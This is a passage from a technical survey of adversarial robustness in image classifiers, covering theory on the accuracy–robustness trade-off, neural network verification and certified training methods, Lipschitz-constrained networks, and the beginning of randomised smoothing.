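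Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, but no fixed list of removals would work for every network. AutoAttack alters the same photograph differently for each network, so it may make a photograph unrecognisable when attacking one but leave it clear when attacking another. A fair score would need new human ratings for every entry, and RobustBench would lose the automatic testing it was designed for. A smaller perturbation budget would produce fewer invalid images and require no ratings, but it would also make the test easier and the scores no longer comparable with earlier ones.

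## Theory on why robustness costs accuracy and data

Robust networks misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do, and they need far more training images. Theorists have proved both effects in simple models of data. Others object that these models don't represent photographs well, and that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation sizes.

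### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a two-class task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 and leaves the mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

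Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with noise of size 1. Pushing all the weak features towards the wrong class moves their average to 0.03 on the wrong side. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
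| Best possible use of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No classifier, however complex, can avoid this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ once ε reaches 2η. The proof compares attacked inputs of class +1 whose strong feature is correct with unaltered inputs of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Both groups have a strong feature of +1 and weak features centred on −η, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. The first group makes up 95% of the attacked inputs of its class, and the second only 5% of the clean inputs of its class. Answering +1 for these inputs therefore gains 19 points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy lost. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

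The result requires a perturbation budget that is large compared with the weak features. At ε = 0.015, the average of the weak features would still give the correct label about 93% of the time.

More data would not help, because the proof applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its input. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

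Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks on subsets of image datasets. With few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much as adding varied training images would. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Their model predicts this pattern because an ordinary network needs plenty of data to use weak features well.

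### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task for which an accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more examples than learning one that is only accurate. An input of class +1 is a fixed pattern θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d entries. An input of class −1 is −θ plus the same kind of noise. The learner estimates θ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x, where w is the estimate.

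Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ² = 40. With a budget of ε = 0.2, the typical accuracies are:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 82% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 99.7% |

After training on one example, the noise in each entry of w is about six times as large as the pattern. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel in the sum w·x. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they add up instead, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w, as with any linear score. Most of that sum is noise, so most of the drop in score comes from the learner's estimation errors. Training on more examples reduces the noise by averaging it.

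Schmidt and colleagues proved how the number of examples required grows with d. When θ has length √d and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For a budget ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy. If σ is of order d^(1/4), any learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of nearly one half. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

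The lower bound covers every learning method because the attacker can cancel whatever a learner could infer about θ from the training examples. Given those examples, the best guess at θ is some vector z. The attacker subtracts z from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given only the training examples, the two classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier learned from them can do better than chance. The attack is allowed as long as no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value. This holds when there are few examples, because z is then close to zero, but as examples accumulate, z approaches θ and becomes too large to remove. The same change works against every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples transfer between classifiers even in this simple model.

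How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every input value either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned thresholds that work in the same way. Adding a thresholding layer before training greatly reduced the number of images an MNIST network needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

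On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This agrees with the theory, as do the later gains from unlabelled and generated images. Testing the √d law itself would require varying the dimension while keeping the task equally hard, which none of these experiments did.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. This result and that of Schmidt and colleagues can both be true, because the 2026 paper counts the examples needed for the hardest possible distribution. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, ordinary learning can already need a number of examples proportional to d in that worst case, which is more than √d. The Gaussian task is unusually easy for ordinary learning, and an attacker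 takes that advantage away. The result for the Gaussian task is more informative about datasets on which ordinary training already works well.

### Features that predict the label but do not survive an attack

If photographs contain anything like the weak features, those features should be detectable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that computes a number from an image. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to the image. The paper argues that ordinary training picks up any useful feature, robust or not, and that attacks work by reversing the non-robust ones.

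To test this, they took each training image, chose a new class for it, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class. To a person the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with clear pictures of ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested that network on unaltered images with their correct labels:

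| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.)

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because all images of a class have the same wrong label. For example, every ship might be labeled a frog. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real ships frogs, make the same kind of mistake for the other classes, and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for real photographs.

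In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated images and altered each one until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those of a chosen training image. The altered images contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks, was considerably more robust than one trained on the originals.

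In a discussion of the work published in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh showed that in the version with random labels, the alterations also shift robust features slightly towards the new class, and that a network can gain a little test accuracy from this leak. The leak cannot explain the version with fixed labels, where the robust features predict the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition counts a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks trained only on such mixtures would not have generalised.

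Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and are useless for training a new one. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their experiments do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

A later philosophical response, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), asks whether the non-robust features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. The experiment cannot settle this because the training and test photographs come from the same collection, so a quirk introduced in assembling it would also count as useful. The figures also don't show how much accuracy a network must lose when it gives up these features. They measure what a network can do with little besides non-robust features, and an image may contain enough robust features to identify it without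 them.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, deny that the trade-off is inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels:

| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair of training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
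| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

(For Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.)

If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and robust at any budget below r. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker with budget ε can move it at most ε away from its own class and no closer than 2r − ε to any other, so the correct class stays nearest while ε is below r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

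Yang and colleagues object that the two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, while those in image datasets do not. But Yang and colleagues measured distances in samples of images, and a sample from overlapping classes can also look well separated. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the model with 10,000 weak features, noise alone would make any two examples differ by several units in at least one feature. The closest pair with different labels would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06, even though no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust.

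The rule also requires knowing every image that a class could contain, which no training set provides. If the labels of a set of widely spaced photographs were shuffled, the classes would still be separated, but nobody could learn to predict the label of a new photograph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not prove that a perfect classifier exists for the whole distribution. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. That is reasonable evidence that the classes seldom come within the budget of each other, but it does not show that anyone can learn the boundary between them.

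In their experiments, a network trained with PGD correctly classified about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The figures for TRADES were about 91% and 48.6%. Networks can therefore be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, and most of the failures occur on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy for TRADES from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust test accuracy to 52.3%. It also narrowed the gap for plain PGD training, but robust test accuracy fell slightly.

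This favours Schmidt and colleagues' explanation that robust learning lacks data over the claim that no classifier can be both robust and accurate. A smaller inherent trade-off is still possible, because a network can memorise its training images without finding features that hold for other images. The networks trained on millions of generated images have recovered much of the lost accuracy on clean images, but they are still less accurate on them than ordinary networks.

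### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

Ordinary training can fail to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution with many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust. Training with standard losses produces an accurate classifier that is not robust, and only robust training finds the one that is both.

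Robust training can also fail, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) considers learners that may repeatedly call a routine that returns the classifier with the lowest robust error on whatever examples they supply. For any number of training examples, it constructs tasks with a perfectly robust classifier on which a learner that makes at most 2^(d+1) − 2 calls has a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time. Here d is the VC dimension of the classifiers, a standard measure of how complex a set of classifiers is. When d = 10, the limit is 2,046 calls. The tasks are built to be hard, so the theorem does not predict how training behaves on photographs, but it shows that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee easy training.

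Robust learning can require many examples even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies data that some linear classifier separates perfectly even under attack. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs does not depend on the dimension, but the paper's lower bound for robust learning grows with it. The paper sets the attacker's budget equal to the full radius at which the classes are separable, whereas in the image datasets the classes are farther apart relative to the budget.

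Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give the most favourable recent result. They allow classifiers of any shape and bound the distance between the boundaries of the most robust classifier and the most accurate one. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. They follow Nakkiran in attributing the trade-off to classifiers that are too simple, and present the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers.

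That description is mistaken, since the theorem covers every classifier, but the two results don't conflict. Morris and colleagues assume that each class's inputs are spread continuously over the space, and a strong feature that is always exactly +1 or −1 breaks this assumption. They also bound how far the boundary moves but don't directly bound how many inputs end up on the wrong side.

The guarantee is weak at the size of real images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the dimension times ε is about 96, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞. The bound therefore restricts the boundary only if the rest of the constant is below about 1/96. With finite data, the proof requires more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 is over 10⁶⁹⁰⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice, because photographs fill only a tiny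 part of the space of possible images, but the theorem does not account for this.

Earlier bounds on how much harder robust learning is than ordinary learning grew with a network's depth and width, which would make large networks look like a poor choice. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a bound that depends on neither. But the term that depends on the amount of data shrinks extremely slowly, at a rate of N^(−1/n) for N examples with n input values, compared with the usual 1/√N. Halving that term for CIFAR-10, where n = 3072, would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. The bound therefore removes a theoretical objection to large robust networks but doesn't explain how many images they need.

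Robey considers a weaker goal that lets a classifier fail on a small share of the allowed changes to each image. In his analysis, this goal eases the trade-off with clean accuracy, and training takes much less computation than adversarial training. The weaker goal suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for the few changes on which the classifier fails.

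## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proving, image by image, that no allowed change causes an error. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs, and they succeed far more often on networks trained to make such proofs easier.

### What a verifier has to prove

For a correctly classified image, a verifier has to show that the lowest margin over the whole budget is positive. The margin is the smallest of the differences between the correct class's score and the other scores, so the verifier can take one rival class at a time. On CIFAR-10 this means nine problems per image:

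minimise z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) over all allowed δ, for each wrong class j.

If all nine minima are positive, the network is robust on that image. A complete verifier finds the exact answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on each minimum, and leaves the image undecided if any of these bounds is negative.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is off when its input is negative and on otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard methods minimise quickly. But some units can switch between on and off within the perturbation budget, and fifty such units have 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, or about 10¹⁵.

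An algorithm might avoid checking all the combinations for some networks, but probably not for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. Melis and colleagues credit this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A short construction that shows why the problem is NP-hard starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not b", all of which must hold. No known algorithm can quickly decide, for every such formula, whether its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

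Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the network adds up penalties. Each clause contributes ReLU(1 − the sum of its terms), where "not b" counts as 1 − b. For "a or not b" the penalty is ReLU(b − a), which is 1 when a is false and b is true, and 0 for the other three true/false combinations. Each variable a also contributes the smaller of a and 1 − a, which the network can compute as a − ReLU(2a − 1).

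The total penalty is 0 at any choice that satisfies the formula. If no choice satisfies it, the total is at least 1 everywhere. To prove the second claim, suppose we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause fails at the rounded point, so all its terms are 0 there. At the original point, those terms add up to at most the total amount by which rounding changed the inputs. They lower the clause's penalty below 1 by no more than that amount, and the penalties on the variables add at least as much to the total.

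Let the margin be the total penalty minus 0.5. It stays positive for every input in the range exactly when the formula has no solution. That range is an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve all such formulas quickly. Trained networks don't encode these formulas, however, so NP-hardness does not imply that any particular photograph is hard to verify.

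### Three bounds on one small network

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units both receive z = x₁ + x₂, and

margin = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + 0.5.

The two units cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every input. A verifier that treats the units separately cannot use this shortcut.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have centres μ and can move by r in either direction, a layer with weights W and biases b has outputs with centres Wμ + b that can move by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then sets any negative end of an interval to zero. In the example, z lies between −2 and 2, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The lowest margin these ranges permit is

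0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5.

No input produces this value, because the first unit outputs 0 only when z is at most 0, and the second outputs 2 only when z is 2. Intervals do not record that both outputs depend on the same z.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line z/2 + 1, which joins its values at the two ends. It also lies on or above the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The margin falls when the first unit's output falls or the second's rises, so the verifier uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second:

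margin ≥ αz − (z/2 + 1) + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)z − 0.5.

With α = 0.5, z drops out and the bound is −0.5. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −1.5, no better than with intervals. In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing the units in each layer with lines until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs alone. The formula for the worst change to a linear score then gives the minimum of that bound over the budget.

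The third method splits the problem by the sign of z. If z is at least 0, both units output z, and the margin is z − z + 0.5 = 0.5. If z is at most 0, both units output 0, and the margin is again 0.5. The true minimum is therefore +0.5, which proves that the network is robust. The same split would not help the interval method, because when z ranges from 0 to 2, each unit does too, and the bound for that case stays at −1.5.

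Branch and bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier computes a bound for the whole budget and, if it is negative, splits the problem into cases by the state of one unit. It discards any case with a positive bound and splits the others again. Once every unit in a case has a fixed state, the bound can be exact, so the search eventually ends. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only if most cases can be discarded early.

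### α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It won the 2026 round of an annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran each tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got none for running out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

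The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust the slopes of all the units together by gradient ascent and stop at any time. In the example it would move α towards 0.5 and raise the bound from −1.5 to −0.5.

The β term adds the constraints from the splits to the bound. A general program splits on one unit at a time, so in the example it may reach a case in which the first unit is on and the second is off. The margin in that case is z + 0.5, which falls to −1.5 at z = −2, but the first unit is on only if z is at least 0. Subtracting βz, with β at least 0, can only lower the margin for those values of z, so z + 0.5 − βz is still a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1, the bound is 0.5 for every z. The program also finds good values of β by gradient ascent, so it can use the constraints without solving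 a separate linear program for each case.

α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude combinations of states that cannot occur together. For small networks it can use mixed integer programming, the exact method that Tjeng and colleagues applied to MNIST.

The competition's test problems give an idea of what verifiers can handle. Two of the networks are small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, one with two layers and the other with three. They classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and the verifier has 100 seconds to prove robustness at 1/255. Another problem uses VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, but some of its test cases allow only one pixel to change.

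Rounding weakens the guarantee slightly, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues describe counterexamples so close to the decision boundary that one program counts them as errors and another does not. The 2026 rules let a counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if it still causes an error when no numerical tolerance is allowed. A certificate therefore depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic as well as the mathematics.

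### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Even the best verifiers make little progress on networks trained only on PGD examples. Certified training changes the network instead. Its simplest form uses interval bounds as a loss. For each wrong class j, let b_j be the interval method's lower bound on z_y − z_j. The loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−b_j)).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with each score difference replaced by its lower bound. Since the loss rises as the differences fall,

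loss on a PGD example ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP.

PGD training reduces the loss on the perturbed inputs that PGD finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss may not fall. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) instead reduces an upper bound, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed.

Among networks that give the same answers, IBP training favours one whose robustness is easy to prove, as the small network above shows. If we multiply the output of both units by a positive number a, the margin becomes a·ReLU(z) − a·ReLU(z) + 0.5. This is still 0.5 for every input, so a has no effect on the PGD training loss. The interval bound becomes 0.5 − 2a, so IBP training lowers a, and once a is below 0.25 the interval method can prove robustness.

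Melis and colleagues estimate that IBP training takes about twice as long per batch as ordinary training, and far less time than PGD training with ten steps. Interval bounds are very wide at first, so training starts with a perturbation budget of zero and increases it gradually. For a budget of 8/255, Melis and colleagues spent 120 of 240 epochs on this increase.

Interval bounds consistently make a better training loss than linear bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the interval loss being relatively smooth and therefore easier to minimise. Researchers therefore train with interval bounds, the loosest kind, and verify with much tighter ones.

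### Mixing interval bounds with PGD examples

IBP training alone lowers clean accuracy considerably. Most newer methods combine it with PGD training, and their losses have the general form

(1 − λ) · (a term computed on a PGD example) + λ · (a term computed from interval bounds),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. De Palma calls a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the PGD loss at λ = 0 to L_IBP at λ = 1. Several methods follow this pattern or come close to it:

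- MTL-IBP takes the weighted average of the two losses.
- CC-IBP averages the score differences instead, and then computes one loss. Suppose there are two classes, the margin on the PGD example is 1 and the interval bound is −3. With λ = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages losses of 0.31 and 3.05 to get 1.68. CC-IBP averages the margins to get −1, for a loss of 1.31.
- SABR computes interval bounds over a small box of radius λε around a PGD example, instead of over the whole budget. In the small network, a box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5) keeps z between 0.8 and 1.2, so the interval bound is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.1, compared with −1.5 for the full range.
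- CC-DIST adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss. This term pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only on PGD examples. It uses both the student's values on the attacked image and their interval bounds.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also uses a PGD-trained teacher, but compares only the output probabilities.

The AD-CERT loss is

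(1 − λ) · KL(teacher's probabilities on x ‖ student's probabilities on the PGD example) + λ · L_IBP.

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses. The first term is ordinary PGD training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label, up to a constant that does not depend on the student. With a correct label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. But if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the divergence is smallest when the student's scores for them differ by log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes training smoother. However, they found that a teacher trained without attacks gave slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 35.37% certified accuracy against 35.85%.

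The best λ, the weight on the interval loss, depends strongly on the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues used 0.01 at 2/255, where a small weight is enough to make branch and bound work. They used 0.5 at 8/255, where the interval loss needs as much weight as the attack loss.

When λ is below 1, none of these losses is guaranteed to be above the worst-case loss. In the SABR example, the positive bound applies only to the small box. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and certified accuracy always comes from running a verifier on the finished network.

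### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues first ran AutoAttack on every test image that the network classified correctly. For images that survived, they tried interval bounds, then linear bounds, then linear bounds with optimised slopes, and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They compared their results with the best published ones:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
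|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

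All the methods except SortNet use ReLU networks. Among these, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at each budget, and CC-DIST has the highest clean accuracy. On MNIST, AD-CERT reaches 98.53% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3.

AD-CERT leads the best earlier ReLU method by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Repeated training runs support a small advantage at 8/255, where AD-CERT averaged 35.78% over three runs by Melis and colleagues and CC-DIST averaged 35.05% over six runs by De Palma. In a direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT scored 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%, but most of this 5.4-point difference probably comes from the training settings. Melis and colleagues trained both methods with settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-DIST runs averaged 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could reduce the difference.

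In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) examined how much published results depend on such choices. They ran an automated search over the training settings of four methods and recorded the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy for each method, instead of a single result for each. At 2/255, better settings raised SABR's earlier clean and certified accuracy by more than a point each. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures. These gains from tuning are larger than AD-CERT's lead in the table.

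They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, though they followed it in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches for settings with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every method did worse. Having fewer training images may explain part of the drop, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The proofs still hold for the images tested, but the bias makes certified accuracy a less reliable predictor of results on new images.

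At 8/255, methods for ReLU networks have barely improved certified accuracy. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% when well tuned, and AD-CERT is only 0.56 points higher. The newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy, by about five to seven points. That gain may be overstated, since Kaulen and colleagues found plain IBP among the best choices at this budget when clean accuracy is the priority.

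Verification takes a lot of computation. Certifying the AD-CERT network for 2/255 took about three days on part of a graphics card, compared with ten hours for 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left their comparisons unchanged and reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

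SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255 comes from a different approach, which is to design the network so that its scores cannot change quickly, whatever its weights. A function f is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d changes f by at most K·d. If f is positive for one class and negative for the other, no change shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that the proof takes only one forward pass because the network computes f(x) anyway.

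SortNet builds on units that measure ℓ∞ distance. A simple unit of this kind outputs the largest difference between any of its inputs and a stored value for that input. If every input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most ε, no matter how many layers are stacked. Each final score can therefore change by at most ε, and the margin by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a margin above 0.063 is enough to certify an image.

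The design works well only at the larger budget. SortNet beats AD-CERT by 4.6 points at 8/255 but trails it by 8 points at 2/255 and by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues note that such units are not smooth and have sparse gradients, which may make them hard to train. De Palma suspects ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

Most Lipschitz networks limit changes in the ℓ2 norm instead. Multiplying the bounds for the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it can be far too large. In the small network above, the layer that computes z, the layer that copies it to two units and the layer that subtracts them each have a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product is about 2.8, although the margin never changes. The bound therefore certifies a distance of only 0.5/2.8, or about 0.18, when the true distance is unlimited.

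Orthogonal weight matrices avoid much of this loss because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. Every layer then has a constant of exactly 1, so their product is also 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains such networks at a much larger scale than before. Earlier methods computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at each step, which is slow. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies the current matrix by one that is very close to a pure rotation, and once per epoch replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

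LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Its non-linear units take the absolute value of some channels and leave the rest unchanged, whereas ReLU would discard every negative value.

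The certified accuracies below are for ℓ2 budgets:

| Dataset | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

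These figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes four times as long as the largest budget in the table.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. That budget is very small for large photographs. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, changes each value by less than 0.1 on the 0-to-255 scale. Hu and colleagues trained another network for a budget of 1, a common choice in work on noise-based certificates, and reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

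LipNeXt's reported gains over earlier Lipschitz networks are 8 points at the budget of 1 and 3 points at 36/255, but the networks used for comparison were much smaller. At the budget of 1, the earlier result of 14.2% came from a network with 51 million weights. At 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million weights and generated training images had already reached 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt. The design does seem to help at similar size. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a LipNeXt network with 64 million weights certified 45.9% of images at 108/255, compared with 42.5% for an earlier network with 68 million.

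Its main advantage may be that it keeps improving with size, whereas Hu and colleagues say earlier designs soon stopped improving. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% at a budget of 1. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 did not raise certified accuracy further.

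## Proving robustness by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common class. It needs only the network's predictions, whereas interval and linear bounds have to follow a change through every layer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can alter the result. Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees of this kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest guarantee that can be derived from each class's share of the predictions alone.

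### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the class that f most often gives to x + η, where η adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Write p_A for the probability of the most common class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every changed image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ below

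R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

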